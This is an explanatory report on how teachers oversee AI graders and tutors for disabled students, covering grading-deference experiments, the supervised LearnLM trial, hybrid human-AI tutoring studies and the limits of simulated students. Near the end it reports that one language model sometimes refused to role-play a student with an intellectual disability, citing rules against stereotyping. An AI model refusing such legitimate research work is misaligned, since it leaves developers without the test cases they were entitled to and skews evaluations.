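The supposed source of the suggested mark also mattered less than the teachers' general reluctance to move far from that mark. Even when a colleague had supposedly given the harsh mark, almost half of the three-point error remained, although the teachers could see which answers were right. Some of the remaining error may be ordinary disagreement about how much credit an answer deserves. The experiment can't separate that disagreement from the teachers' reluctance, because no group marked the exercise without a suggestion.

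When the mark was too generous, teachers left even more of the error in place, and the AI label made no significant difference. Generous errors can hurt disabled students by hiding a need for help. But most of the errors described so far are harsh, such as demoting Callum and rejecting words that Sam read correctly. The label made teachers less likely to correct harsh errors.

The teachers deferred to the AI even though, on average, they were slightly unwilling to let AI grade their students and rated the AI grader as less able than the colleague. "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant," Megalokonomou says in Dolan's *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (2026). Warning teachers that AI makes mistakes is therefore unlikely to be enough to help them catch them.

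It isn't clear why the label had this effect. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took harshness as a sign of competence, and they attribute 73% of the effect to the grader's perceived ability. That is hard to reconcile with teachers rating the AI's ability lower. Teachers also gave these ratings after choosing their mark, so some may have rated the grader to fit their decision.

The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology. The differences between these groups and other teachers are uncertain, but the results give schools no reason to assume that the teachers most confident with technology will be the best reviewers.

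The experiment excluded special schools, and the teachers' task was easier than it would be in practice because they could work out the right mark from the list. Callum's case is harder. His answers were wrong, so a teacher who re-marks them will agree with the software about every one. The software's mistake was to conclude that he can't multiply, and a list of right and wrong answers doesn't reveal that mistake.

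The same researchers have registered another experiment, *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (2025), to test whether context and explanations help teachers tell good AI advice from bad.

### The Eedi trial

The results of a British trial were more favourable to human oversight. The LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi (2025), in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, tested a supervised AI tutor with 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five secondary schools. Eedi runs a mathematics platform built on multiple-choice questions, and LearnLM was a Google language model with extra training in teaching.

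The researchers randomly assigned 91 students to get a written hint after a mistake and 74 to chat with a tutor. They then randomly assigned each chat to either a human tutor alone or LearnLM supervised by a human tutor. The 17 tutors were all qualified teachers, and they both tutored students themselves and supervised LearnLM.

In a supervised chat, LearnLM received the question, the student's wrong answer and the misconception that usually leads to that answer. It drafted a message, and the tutor approved, edited or replaced it before the student saw anything. Tutors were told to revise each draft until they would be happy to send it as their own.

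LearnLM wrote 3,617 drafts, and the tutors sent 74.4% of them unchanged. The tutors changed the other 926 for these main reasons:

- 44.3% of the changes adjusted the pace, usually to let a student move on after getting the answer right.
- 33.6% made the message clearer or corrected its facts or context.
- 19.5% changed the tone.

The tutors found no harmful drafts and only five with factual errors, or 0.1% of the total. In one, LearnLM misreported which answer the student had chosen. However, the tutors looked for errors only among the drafts they had changed, so the count excludes any mistake they missed during the chat, and 0.1% is a minimum. If 1% of the 2,691 approved drafts also contained an error, the true rate would be about 0.9%.

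The table gives the learning results, adjusted for students' earlier performance.

| Outcome | Written hint | Human tutor alone | Supervised LearnLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the original mistake | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Got any later question in the unit right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Got the first question of the next unit right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The supervised AI did about as well as human tutors on the first two measures. On the third it was 5.5 percentage points ahead, but the 95% interval runs from 1.4 points behind to 12.4 points ahead. The researchers counted chats that students cancelled before the first message as written hints, so the tutoring results leave out students who gave up immediately.

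These results show that a supervised AI can tutor well, but not how much the supervision contributed. Measuring that would require a group of students who used LearnLM without a supervisor, which Eedi's second trial also lacks. According to Eedi's *Launched*, the trial covers 1,525 students in ten schools, and a person still reviews every AI message. Eedi planned to share results in summer 2026, but none seem to be public yet. Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* (December 2026) reports a different study, which found AI teaching largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition.

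The first trial did not report results for students with SEN or how many took part. If one in six students in the tutoring group had SEN, there would be about 12, too few for a reliable comparison. In The 74's *AI tutors, with a little human help, offer 'reliable' instruction, study finds*, Liz Cohen of the education group 50CAN warns that frustrated students are likely to give up sooner on a tutor with no human involved.

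LearnLM's instructions also show how an error could get past a careful supervisor. They required the model to use "brief, simple language" with any student whose predicted score was below 50%. If a student's predicted score were too low because they read slowly, the drafts would be simpler than necessary, and the supervisor would have no obvious reason to change them.

### What it costs to check everything

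The researchers also ran a small simulation in which six tutors handled chats with colleagues playing students. With LearnLM drafting the messages, a tutor could manage 3.5 chats at once instead of 2.3, but each chat took longer. The researchers estimate that a tutor could complete 41 chats an hour instead of 35, at a cost of £0.86 each instead of £1.00.

Checking every message therefore uses up most of the time the AI might save. At about eight drafts per chat, 41 chats an hour means checking roughly 330 drafts, or one every 11 seconds. That may be long enough to spot a wrong number, but it leaves little time to consider why a student is struggling.

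Bibi Groot of Eedi suggested to The 74 that the AI could tutor first, with a person stepping in when a student derails the conversation or has a persistent misconception. This would save much more time, but somebody or something would have to notice that the student needs help, and a student who quietly stops trying is easier to miss than one who derails the chat.

### What approval rates don't show

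Schools may misjudge an AI tutor if they rely on how often teachers accept its work. *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,349 AI drafts of feedback on students' short answers. The 117 teachers, many of them in Brazil, sent 77.8% of the drafts unchanged, close to the 74.4% in the Eedi trial. About half of the teachers never changed a draft, while the most active tenth changed roughly two-thirds or more of theirs.

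A high approval rate could mean that the drafts were good or that the teachers weren't reading them closely. The teachers reviewed only 11.5 drafts each on average, so some who never changed a draft may have seen just a few good ones. Borchers and colleagues did not check whether the approved drafts were correct.

Teachers' changes to the AI's output aren't always improvements either. Teachers often cut a detailed explanation down to a short correction. A dyslexic student might find the shorter version easier to read but miss the reasoning.

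Some teachers clearly exercise their own judgement. In *Double-Edged Sword or Sharp Tool?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied a writing system in 120 Chinese schools in which teachers screened the AI's suggestions and gave their own grade. On first drafts, the teachers' grades averaged 75.2 out of 100 and the AI's 80.7. These averages can't show whose grades were fairer, or whether teachers raised AI grades that were too low.

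Students can catch mistakes too. In *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025), teachers reported that students questioned the AI's marks. But this protects some students better than others. Ruth can't see a diagram to check its description, and Sam may believe the software when it wrongly marks a word as misread.

### How many errors get through

The number of errors that reach students depends on three things:

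errors reaching students = decisions × error rate × (1 − detection rate)

The detection rate is the share of all the AI's errors that the teacher finds and corrects. If she checks only some of the AI's decisions, the rate can't be higher than the share of errors in the decisions she checks.

In an example with invented numbers, a teacher has 25 students, and an AI tutor makes 40 decisions a week about each of them, such as marks, hints and changes of level, for a total of 1,000. The tutor gets 2.5% of its decisions wrong for 22 of the students and 15% wrong for the other three, who are disabled. It therefore makes 40 errors a week, one for each of the 22 students and six for each of the three disabled students.

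Suppose the teacher catches half of the errors among the decisions she checks, and each check takes 30 seconds.

| What the teacher checks | Time per week | Errors reaching the 22 students | Errors reaching the three disabled students | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 22 | 18 | 40 |
| 200 decisions chosen at random | 1 h 40 min | 20 | 16 | 36 |
| All 120 decisions about the disabled students and 80 others | 1 h 40 min | 21 | 9 | 30 |
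| Everything | 8 h 20 min | 11 | 9 | 20 |

Checking at random takes more than an hour and a half and removes only four errors. Concentrating on the disabled students takes the same time and removes ten, although each of those students still gets three wrong decisions a week. This works only if the teacher knows which students the software misjudges. She would still need to check some of the other students' work, because a child among them may have an undiagnosed disability.

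The teacher may also catch fewer than half of the errors about disabled students, because a low mark looks plausible for a student who often struggles. If she catches only a quarter, 13 or 14 errors a week still reach the three students, even when she checks every decision about them.

The table is for a teacher who checks each decision before it takes effect, as the human tutors did in the Eedi trial. Many AI tutors act immediately, so all 40 errors would reach students, and checking could only shorten how long they last. To reduce the work, a school could let the AI tutor choose the next exercise by itself and require a teacher's approval only for the decisions that matter most, such as moving a student down a level.

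### What teachers need to overrule the software

Marras and Pasqualotto (2026), in *Negotiating assistive technologies and AI in inclusive education*, held seven focus groups with 46 teachers in Italian-speaking Switzerland and northern Italy. All worked in schools that included students with neurodevelopmental differences, and 24 were specialist or support teachers. Only 12 had used AI tools in their teaching, so the discussions are better evidence of what teachers think they would need than of how they behave when the software is wrong.

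Teachers needed to be able to explain the AI's recommendations to parents. One specialist teacher said that without understanding a recommendation, they would be "accountable for something I do not really control". If Callum's parents ask why he is back on easier work, an estimate of 15% mastery doesn't give his teacher much to explain or dispute. It would help her more to know which two questions he got wrong, how long he took, and that he gets bare sums right. A fluent explanation from the AI could make things worse if it only made the wrong conclusion more convincing.

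The same teacher wanted to decide whether a recommendation "makes sense for that student", which requires knowing the student. Eedi's tutors used that kind of knowledge when they let a frustrated student move on. Someone who has heard Callum read would suspect the word problems long before someone who has only seen his scores. For a disabled student, the best reviewer may therefore be a support teacher or teaching assistant, even if only the class teacher has access to the dashboard.

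Teachers in the focus groups also said they had too little time and training. One said, "We barely manage the regular program." They were talking about trying out new tools, but reviewing an AI tutor's decisions would have to fit into the same hours. If a school expects a teacher to spend 1 hour 40 minutes a week on checks, it has to take something else off her timetable.

The teachers also wanted to make the final decision. For that, a correction has to change what the software does next. When a teacher rescores a passage in Amira, the software doesn't learn from it how the child speaks. Overruling the software should also take no more effort than accepting its decision, because people readily let errors stand when correcting them takes extra work.

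### Testing the reviewers

Megalokonomou told Dolan that human oversight needs "structured checks and clear accountability mechanisms". Teachers could, for example, mark a sample of work before they see the AI's mark, so that they have their own judgement to compare with it. The Greek experiment suggests that this could help, but didn't test the idea. Marking first takes longer, so a school might reserve it for decisions with lasting consequences and for students whose work the software is likely to mark wrongly because of their disability.

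A school could also measure teachers' detection rate directly by adding known mistakes to the decisions they review and counting how many they catch. It would have to remove any planted mistakes that teachers missed before they reached students. If teachers caught 10 of 20 planted mistakes, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 27% to 73%. If they caught 100 of 200, the range would narrow to about 43% to 57%.

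The planted mistakes should resemble the ones that disabled students face. One could be a clear recording of a child saying "wabbit" for "rabbit", with the word marked as misread. Another could be a record like Callum's, in which every answer is marked correctly but the recommendation is wrong. A teacher who is good at catching wrong marks might still miss a wrong recommendation.

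## Human tutors working alongside the software

In the Eedi trial, teachers checked every message the AI tutor drafted. Human tutors can also work alongside the software without checking its output. *Towards Breaking the Learning System Wall Using Multimodal Tutoring Transcriptions* (2026) describes this arrangement, known as hybrid human-AI tutoring, in which the software guides a student's practice while a human tutor concentrates on what the software does badly or can't do.

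Helping a student and correcting the software's record of his progress are separate jobs. A tutor who sits with Callum may notice within a minute that he is misreading the question, and read it aloud, but multiplication stays red on his dashboard until someone changes it. A teacher who only corrects the dashboard hasn't helped him with the next word problem.

### What a visiting tutor does

Much of the evidence comes from Personalized Learning Squared (PLUS), a middle-school mathematics programme founded by Ken Koedinger of Carnegie Mellon University. Students practise on commercial software such as IXL, i-Ready or MATHia during the school day, each in a separate Zoom room. Trained university students move between the rooms, typically with about four students per tutor, so each student gets five to eight minutes of a tutor's time in a half-hour session. The programme costs about $700 per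 student a year, compared with $3,500 to $4,300 for intensive human tutoring.

Tutors also have to decide whom to visit. *Improving Student Learning with Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring* (Thomas, Lin and colleagues, 2024) points out that the students who ask for help are often the more confident ones. PLUS tutors therefore visit everyone in turn, or follow a dashboard that flags students who seem idle or stuck. Such a dashboard could easily flag Callum as idle when he is only reading slowly. That error would just bring a tutor to his screen, which does much less harm than moving him down a level.

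Even short visits from a human tutor seem to help. Borchers, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Brief but Impactful*, matched tutors' conversations with MATHia's logs in a programme for 191 seventh- and eighth-graders. Students completed more steps per minute while a tutor was with them and for some time afterwards, however long the visit lasted. The most effective conversations broke the problem into concrete steps and organized the student's work.

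The main analysis excluded about a quarter of the visits because the student in those visits did nothing in the software within a minute of the tutor speaking. Excluding them probably makes the visits look more productive than they were, although the results held when the researchers allowed five minutes. None of the study's four research questions concerns disability.

### The Neglected 15%

The PLUS team studied disabled students directly in *The Neglected 15%* (Thomas and colleagues, 2024), named for the share of US students in special education. Their earlier work had suggested that lower-achieving students gain more from human tutors, and they expected disabled students to benefit too.

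The study took place in two urban, low-income middle schools where disabled and non-disabled students learn together. The Pennsylvania school had 362 students, 27% of them with disabilities, and the California school had 733, 16% of them with disabilities. Together they had about 215 disabled students, a large number for this field.

Koedinger and Gupta describe the Pennsylvania comparison in *PLUS Personalized Learning Squared*. For nine weeks in fall 2023, the 362 students used IXL with human tutors, while 399 students at another school used IXL alone. At the second school, 28% of students had an IEP, almost the same share as at the first. Students at both schools took a standard mathematics test before and after.

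The researchers measured how much students practised, how many skills they became proficient in according to the software, and how much their test scores rose. Students with human tutors did better on all three measures than students with software alone, and the same was true among disabled students. The tutors also raised practice and proficiency more for disabled students than for others. Disabled students' test gains only "trend higher", meaning the extra gain wasn't statistically significant.

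### Why the practice result is stronger than the test result

Practice is easier to measure than learning. The software logs every exercise for nine weeks, but students are tested only at the start and the end, and each score depends partly on how the student felt that day. The gain is the difference between the two scores, so it contains the errors in both. If chance typically shifts a score by ten points, it shifts the gain by about 14, while a student may learn only a few points' worth of mathematics in nine weeks.

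Practice is also what the tutors were trying to change. A test score rises only if the student practises more, completes more lessons as a result, and then remembers the material in a different setting. The effect can shrink at each step.

Detecting an extra gain for disabled students is harder still, because it means comparing two effects, each with its own uncertainty. The Pennsylvania comparison had roughly 98 disabled students with tutors and 112 without. With groups of that size, a simple analysis would have an 80% chance of detecting an extra gain only if it was nearly half a standard deviation of students' gains. The researchers describe disabled students' test gains as "statistically at least as high" as those of others, but a non-significant difference alone doesn't establish that.

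The proficiency result also has a weakness, because it comes from the software's own scoring. If a tutor reads word problems aloud to Callum, his multiplication score will rise at once. The higher score would be more accurate, but it wouldn't mean he had learned more mathematics.

### One school against another

*The Neglected 15%* is a quasi-experiment, meaning the researchers compared groups without randomly assigning students to them. In Pennsylvania, every student with a tutor attended one school and every student without one attended another. If the first school also had better mathematics teachers that term, their effect would look like an effect of tutoring. Adding more students wouldn't separate the two effects, because each group would still come from a single school.

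The school with tutors also started with lower test scores. Its students may have had more room to improve, or they may have been learning more slowly, so the comparison could overstate or understate the tutors' effect.

The extra gain in practice for disabled students is somewhat less likely to come from other differences between the schools. A good mathematics teacher should help disabled and non-disabled students alike, and comparing the two groups within each school removes any influence that affects both equally. It doesn't remove influences that mainly affect disabled students. If the first school had just hired another special education aide, for example, the aide's effect would be wrongly credited to the tutors.

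The comparison also does not show which part of the tutoring mattered. Tutors explained mathematics, encouraged students and noticed when students stopped working, and a student might have responded to any of these. The 98 disabled students with tutors were too few to show which disabilities the tutoring suits best.

The researchers have a stake in the outcome as well. Koedinger founded PLUS, and Danielle Thomas leads its research.

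### A full year with tutors

Nine weeks is a short time to change test scores. *Human Tutoring Improves the Impact of AI Tutor Use on Learning Outcomes* (Gurung, Lin and colleagues, 2025) follows the programme for a full school year. It compares 356 seventh-graders who had i-Ready and weekly human tutoring with 317 from the year before who had i-Ready alone. All the students attended the same school, and the researchers matched the two groups on characteristics such as earlier scores, family income and special education status.

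Students with tutors moved up 0.20 grade levels a month in the software, compared with 0.16 for the others. Over nine months, this difference adds up to 0.36 grade levels, which the researchers report as the tutored group's lead at the end of the year. But in their model, the tutored students started 0.12 grade levels behind, so their final lead would be about 0.24. The starting gap was small enough to be due to chance.

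The groups did not differ overall on the state test. The researchers suggest that a seventh-grade test may miss progress by students who are still working on sixth-grade material. More time in i-Ready was associated with higher test scores, mainly among students who had tutors. Each additional 3.26 hours was associated with scores 0.28 standard deviations higher for those students and 0.06 higher for the rest. However, nobody assigned students to spend more time in i-Ready, and those who did may have been more motivated to begin with.

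About 13.5% of the students in the dataset received special education. At that rate, around 48 of the students with tutors would have received it. The researchers used this information only for matching and give no separate results for these students, so the findings can't confirm or contradict *The Neglected 15%*.

### Giving tutors different roles

A tutor who visits everyone in turn spends as much time with students who are doing well as with those who are stuck. Gurung, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles*, divided tutors' time by need instead. The 635 students, in grades 5 to 8 of one school, used IXL alone in the fall and with tutors in the spring. Students whose previous state test score was below the median for their grade got a visit of about seven and a half minutes each session. Students at or above the median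 got one to three minutes, and only if they asked.

The researchers expressed each student's test progress as a multiple of the national norm. Among the 287 students close to the median, progress rose from about 1.3 times the norm in the fall to 1.9 times in the spring. Across all students with earlier scores, the rise was less than half as large and was not statistically significant.

The school's average scores suggest that something besides tutoring affected the results. The table compares the rise from winter to spring with the norm for each grade.

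| Grade | National norm (points) | Rise in the school's average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 13 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 3 | 7 |

Fifth-graders gained more than three times the norm, while sixth- and seventh-graders did no better than the norm with the same kind of tutoring. Gurung and colleagues describe the effect as consistent across grades, which is hard to reconcile with these averages. Without a group that used only software in the spring, it isn't possible to tell how much the tutors contributed.

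There is also some evidence that the visits helped lower-scoring students catch up. Their test progress improved more than that of students who had to ask for help, although the difference near the median could be chance (*p* = 0.065). In IXL itself, however, higher-scoring students became proficient in more additional skills than lower-scoring students did.

The study reports no data on disability, and a low test score is a poor substitute for that data. Callum would probably get visits, because his reading lowers his score. Imran, the autistic twelve-year-old, might score above the median and then have to ask for help through a chat message or a raised-hand button. If he finds asking difficult, this policy gives him less help than visiting every student in turn. A school could avoid this problem by letting teachers add students to the visit list regardless of their scores.

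The evidence is stronger for larger amounts of human tutoring time. Gurung and colleagues cite a year-long randomized trial by Bhatt and others in which students alternated daily between a human tutor and an AI tutor. Their state test scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations, close to the 0.26 that another trial had found for daily human tutoring, and the alternating schedule cost about 30% less.

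PLUS may get its own randomized trial. J-PAL, a research network that specializes in such trials, describes a proposal covering 20 to 25 schools and 4,800 to 6,000 students in *It Takes a Village (Plus AI)*. If 15% of the students were in special education, the trial would include 720 to 900 of them, enough for a much better test of whether they gain more than others. The description doesn't include that comparison among the planned analyses.

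### Getting students to use the software at all

Human tutors can't improve what students get from software that the students hardly open. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports randomized trials in two school districts where children had time set aside for an AI reading tutor. Some children worked alone, and others worked in small groups with a person who encouraged them and sorted out technical problems but didn't teach reading. In District A the helpers were after-school programme staff, and in District B they were middle-school students who were good at English.

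| | District A (174 children) | District B (181 children) |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes a week, working alone | 2.2 | 5.2 |
| Extra minutes with a helper | 1.0 | 4.4 |
| Stories a week, working alone | 0.28 | 1.14 |
| Extra stories with a helper | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| Effect on reading score (standard deviations) | −0.05 | −0.13 |

The software's provider recommends at least 30 minutes a week. Children with a helper read 71% to 80% more stories, but use was so low that this added less than two hours over the whole study. Neither effect on reading scores was statistically significant. The children practiced too little for the trials to show whether the software works or whether a helper makes it work better.

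Among the children working alone, those who used the software were less likely to be in special education than those who never used it. Schools may have excused some disabled children as an accommodation, although the plan was for everyone to take part. Others may have found the software hard to use, or given up because it didn't recognize their speech correctly. Children who never log in would miss out even on a program that works, as Dysolve did in its trial.

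Helpers might therefore matter most for disabled children. The researchers suggest this too, but they don't report the helpers' effect on these children separately. Having a helper significantly changed how much children used the software on average, but not whether a child ever used it.

### Alpha School

Alpha School, a US network of private schools, has instead handed much of its academic teaching to software. Students work with an AI tutor for two hours each morning and spend afternoons in workshops on subjects such as coding and public speaking, as Randolph reports in *Alpha School's AI teaching model is expanding. Does it work?* Most campuses charge between $40,000 and $75,000 a year. In August 2026, the company planned to grow to roughly 50 campuses that fall.

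Carl Hendrick, a learning scientist at Alpha, compares training its models to training a self-driving car, which has to learn about wobbling cyclists and children who run into the road. Randolph counts "learning differences" among the school's equivalents of these hazards. A network of expensive private schools may not enrol enough students like Ruth or Sam for its models to learn from.

Alpha has not released the data behind its claims about results, so outside researchers can't use it to check how disabled students do. The best evidence in the article comes from a randomized experiment in a Harvard physics course, with a different AI tutor and much older students. The median learning gain was more than twice as large with the tutor as in an active-learning class. Kelly Miller, one of the professors who ran the experiment, speaks well of Alpha's approach but uses AI for basic material so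 she can spend class time on harder work. She asks what the point is without a relationship between teacher and student.

The adults who supervise Alpha's students generally aren't trained educators. Their lack of training may not matter much for encouragement, since the middle-school helpers in District B got younger children to read more, but it matters more when the software's assessment of a student is wrong. An untrained adult could see that Callum is working hard and still not realize that his wrong answers come from trouble with reading rather than multiplication.

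Such a mistake could also harm him more at Alpha than elsewhere. Students who miss their targets spend longer than two hours with the software, so a child it wrongly marks down could end up spending more time with it. In an ordinary school, he would at least have a mathematics lesson with a teacher who might notice the error.

A public school that adopted this timetable would also be legally required to provide everything in each disabled student's IEP, including Callum's sessions with a reading specialist. Private schools generally don't have this duty towards students whose parents enrol them, so good results at a private campus wouldn't show that a public school could cut its teaching staff and still meet its students' IEPs.

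## Designing and testing tutors with disabled students

A human tutor who reads Callum's word problems aloud is making up for a flaw in the exercises. Developers could fix the exercises instead, but first they need to know what goes wrong in special education classrooms. For *Challenges and Design Opportunities for AI-based Tutoring and Assessment Software*, Williams, Seehorne and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, interviewed 18 US special education teachers about the software they use.

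### What teachers found unusable

Callum is invented, but one teacher described a student much like him. The boy kept failing in DreamBox, an adaptive mathematics program, because he had trouble understanding the questions. His teacher didn't think he was weak at mathematics, but DreamBox couldn't distinguish between trouble understanding the questions and trouble with the mathematics.

Another teacher described the opposite error. Some students understand stories better than factual texts, because a story gives more clues to hard words. The software gave them one overall comprehension level, which was too high for science passages and word problems. Williams and colleagues link such misjudgements to a common complaint that programs move students up or down in sudden jumps.

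Teachers also had trouble matching the software's reports to a student's IEP. The software measures progress against a grade level, while the IEP sets goals for an individual student, who may be working several grades below others their age. A student can therefore meet every goal in the plan and still appear to be failing on the dashboard. Teachers tracked IEP goals separately, often on paper. Some also ran several programs in one class because no single program suited everyone.

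Teachers said they wanted one program that would work for students with different disabilities, keep parents informed and suggest how to reteach a topic. Williams and colleagues propose that teachers enter the formats a student needs and the definition of mastery in the student's plan. The program would then start with suitable settings and report progress towards the student's goals.

The researchers recruited teachers through Reddit, so the sample probably over-represents teachers who are comfortable with technology. The interviews can't show how often these errors happen, and they record what teachers think students need, not what students think.

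### One exercise, several ways in

Universal Design for Learning (UDL) is a framework for planning lessons that, from the start, give students several ways to take in material, engage with it and show what they know. The idea comes from architecture, where designing a building without steps is cheaper than adding a ramp later.

In *UDL and the PADI Process*, Rose, Murray and Gravel (2012) apply the framework to school science tests. They separate the difficulty a question is supposed to have from the difficulty its format adds. For example, an optician testing eyesight must show every patient letters of the same size from the same distance. A teacher using that chart to test whether children know the alphabet should enlarge the letters, because children with poor eyesight would otherwise fail even if they knew it.

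Callum's tutor asked how many eggs there are in four boxes of six. The skill is to recognize that equal groups call for multiplication and then to work out 4 × 6. Here is one way to redesign the exercise without changing that skill:

| Change | Difficulty it removes | Version that would change the skill |
|---|---|---|
| The tutor can read the problem aloud | Decoding print | The tutor says "multiply four by six" |
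| A picture, with a text description, shows four closed boxes labelled 6 | Holding the details in mind | The picture shows 24 eggs to count |
| The student can type, say or select the answer | Typing or speaking | The only choices are 24 and 3 |
| There is no time limit | Reading speed | None, unless the goal is quick recall |
| The student can choose eggs or football cards | Lack of interest | The student can choose smaller numbers |

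Ruth can use the description of the picture, and Ben can read the problem instead of hearing it. Sam can type his answer if the software gets his speech wrong.

Every support also adds its own demands. Rose and colleagues point out that a calculator removes the difficulty of arithmetic but requires the student to know how to use it. Students therefore need to practise with a support before a tutor draws conclusions from their answers.

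Some evidence suggests that UDL helps. King-Sears, Stefanidis and colleagues (2023), in *Achievement of learners receiving UDL instruction*, pooled 20 controlled studies of learners from preschool to adulthood and found an average gain of 0.43 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 67th. However, critics have long complained that UDL is too loosely defined to test, and developers can't tell from an average across very different lessons which change to make.

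### Conditional inference

Mislevy, Haertel and colleagues (2013), in *Conditional Inferences Related to Focal and Additional Knowledge, Skills, and Abilities*, apply the same reasoning to interpreting test scores. A traditional test gives everyone the same questions under the same conditions. Some questions will suit some students better than others, but the designers assume that these differences average out. Mislevy and colleagues call this marginal inference. It fails when the same barrier appears in every question, as print does for Callum.

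Their alternative, conditional inference, takes account of what each student needs in order to get at the question. The format varies from student to student, while the knowledge being tested stays the same. A simplified version of their model is

P(correct) = *π* + (1 − *π*) × *H* × *f*

where *π* is the chance of guessing correctly and *f* depends on the student's skill and the difficulty of the question. *H* is 1 if the student can clear every hurdle in the format, such as reading the text or using a mouse, and 0 if even one hurdle stops them.

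Suppose Callum's *f* is 0.9 and a multiplication question has four possible answers, so *π* is 0.25. If he can read the question, he has a 92.5% chance of getting it right. If he can't, his chance is 25%, the same as for a student who has never learned to multiply, so his answer contains no information about his mathematics. Callum actually misreads only some questions, and Mislevy and colleagues suggest that *H* could fall gradually instead of dropping straight to 0.

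In the model, giving Callum a higher slip rate stops the tutor from inferring too much from his wrong answers, but still leaves it with weak evidence. Reading the question aloud gives it better evidence.

A tutor could try to work out each student's hurdles from the pattern of answers, but Mislevy and colleagues consider this generally impractical because the software has to estimate both the hurdles and the skill from the same data. They prefer to match the format to needs the school already knows about, for example from an IEP.

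As with feedback on essays, whether a change is fair depends on what the exercise measures. Having Amira read the passage aloud to the student would defeat the purpose. Getting Smart's *Pathological Explanations for Learning Differences* (2026) gives the example of a spelling bee, which is meant to test spelling but requires speaking aloud. A child who stammers could know how to spell every word and still do badly.

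### SYNAPSE, tested by 19 people

SYNAPSE is an AI tutor for programming and software security. Ferrara and Sami (2026) describe its design as "neurodivergent-first", with a focus on students who have ADHD or similar difficulties with planning and attention. Students practise on a web shop with deliberate security flaws. The tutor's hints start with the underlying idea, then suggest an approach, and finally show part of a worked example from a different problem.

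The platform offers eighteen accessibility features throughout, including a dyslexia font, a reading mask, read-aloud, a focus mode and voice input. Anyone can turn them on, so students don't have to disclose a diagnosis.

In a pilot in early 2026, 26 volunteers registered and 19 completed a session. Seven of the 19 described themselves as neurodivergent. The average usability score was 76.4 out of 100 (the usual benchmark is 68), and the neurodivergent and neurotypical groups were less than a point apart. Neurodivergent participants reported slightly less mental demand and effort but more frustration (2.7 out of 5, versus 2.3). They also rated the AI's help a little lower (4.5, versus 5.0). With only seven people in the group, the frustration gap would disappear if three of them had chosen a rating one point lower.

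Ferrara and Sami say the similar scores are consistent with accessible design lowering barriers. But the pilot can't show whether the accessibility features made the scores similar, because nobody used a version without them. The results also leave out the seven volunteers who registered but didn't finish, some of whom may have found the platform hard to use. The pilot provides almost no evidence on learning, because only three people completed the security tasks. All three chose the right fixes.

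### DiverseClaire, tested by a language model

In *DiverseClaire*, Wong, Jiang and Li (2026) revised a week of lecture slides from an introductory programming course at Stanford University. They removed duplicate slides, described the images, enlarged the text and produced accessible PDFs. They tested the slides with Claude 4 Sonnet rather than with students, asking it to play dyslexic, autistic and neurotypical students and students with ADHD, and to answer questions about the material.

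The paper calls the score a proportion, although it goes up to 5.00. All the figures are multiples of one-sixth, so the score is probably the number of runs out of five with a correct answer, averaged over six questions. The table shows five of the nine conditions.

| Slides | Dyslexic | ADHD | Autistic | Neurotypical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| Original | 0.67 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 4.17 |
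| Original with accessibility features | 0.50 | 2.67 | 1.83 | 4.83 |
| Fewer slides | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 5.00 |
| All revisions combined | 2.17 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.83 |

Wong and colleagues conclude that inaccessible slides held back the simulated neurodivergent students. They also report that the simulated autistic students scored lower with all seven revised versions than with the original.

The top row undermines both conclusions. Without any slides, the simulated dyslexic student got no questions right, while the neurotypical one got some right, so inaccessible slides can't explain that gap. The model seems to have simulated dyslexia and ADHD as a lack of programming ability.

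Some of the revisions may have made no meaningful difference to the model. It answered from passages retrieved from the slides, and enlarging the text on a slide does not make a retrieved passage easier to read. The scores are therefore no reason for a lecturer to keep the original slides for autistic students or to replace them for dyslexic ones.

### Why developers use simulated students

Recruiting disabled students takes time, money and ethical approval, while simulated students are available immediately and can repeat the same lesson many times. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 studies of tutoring with language models. Fourteen used simulated students, and only ten measured whether real people learned.

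Language models often simulate students poorly even when the simulated student has no disability. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) asked language models to take a reading test as Norwegian fifth-graders. Real students averaged 69%, while the models scored close to 100%. Random guessing matched the real spread of scores better than any leading model did, and more capable models imitated the students less accurately. Teachers cited in *StudentSim* (2026) found simulated students too attentive, emotionally flat and too sophisticated in their language.

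Adding a disability to the role can make the model fail in the other direction, by performing too poorly. In *Bias Runs Deep* (2023), a model's accuracy on some reasoning tasks fell by more than 35% when it played a physically disabled person, although a physical disability doesn't impair reasoning. A model may also refuse the role. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) reports that one model sometimes declined to play a person with an intellectual disability, citing rules against stereotyping. If a developer drops the failed runs, the test leaves out those students.

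### A simulated student who changes during the lesson

A developer who tests a tutor over a whole lesson needs the simulated student's disability to stay the same throughout. Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) tested whether simulated ADHD stays stable in *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*. They had five models play students with low, moderate or high symptom levels and talk about their school day for nine turns. After every three turns, the simulated student filled in an ADHD questionnaire, and three language models rated the symptoms visible in what it had just said. Both scores ran from 0 to 36.

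In open conversation, the way students with high symptom levels described themselves changed by only 0.1 points, but their visible symptoms fell by 4.0 points. When the researchers replaced the open conversation with fixed questions about lectures, group work and homework, visible symptoms fell by only 0.1 points.

The models may still have been playing the role. As the researchers point out, the open conversations may have moved on to subjects that gave the student less chance to show symptoms. Either way, if a simulated student seems more focused at the end of a lesson than at the start, the developer may credit the tutor for a change that would have happened anyway. Comparing the lesson with a neutral conversation of the same length would help to separate the tutor's effect from that change.

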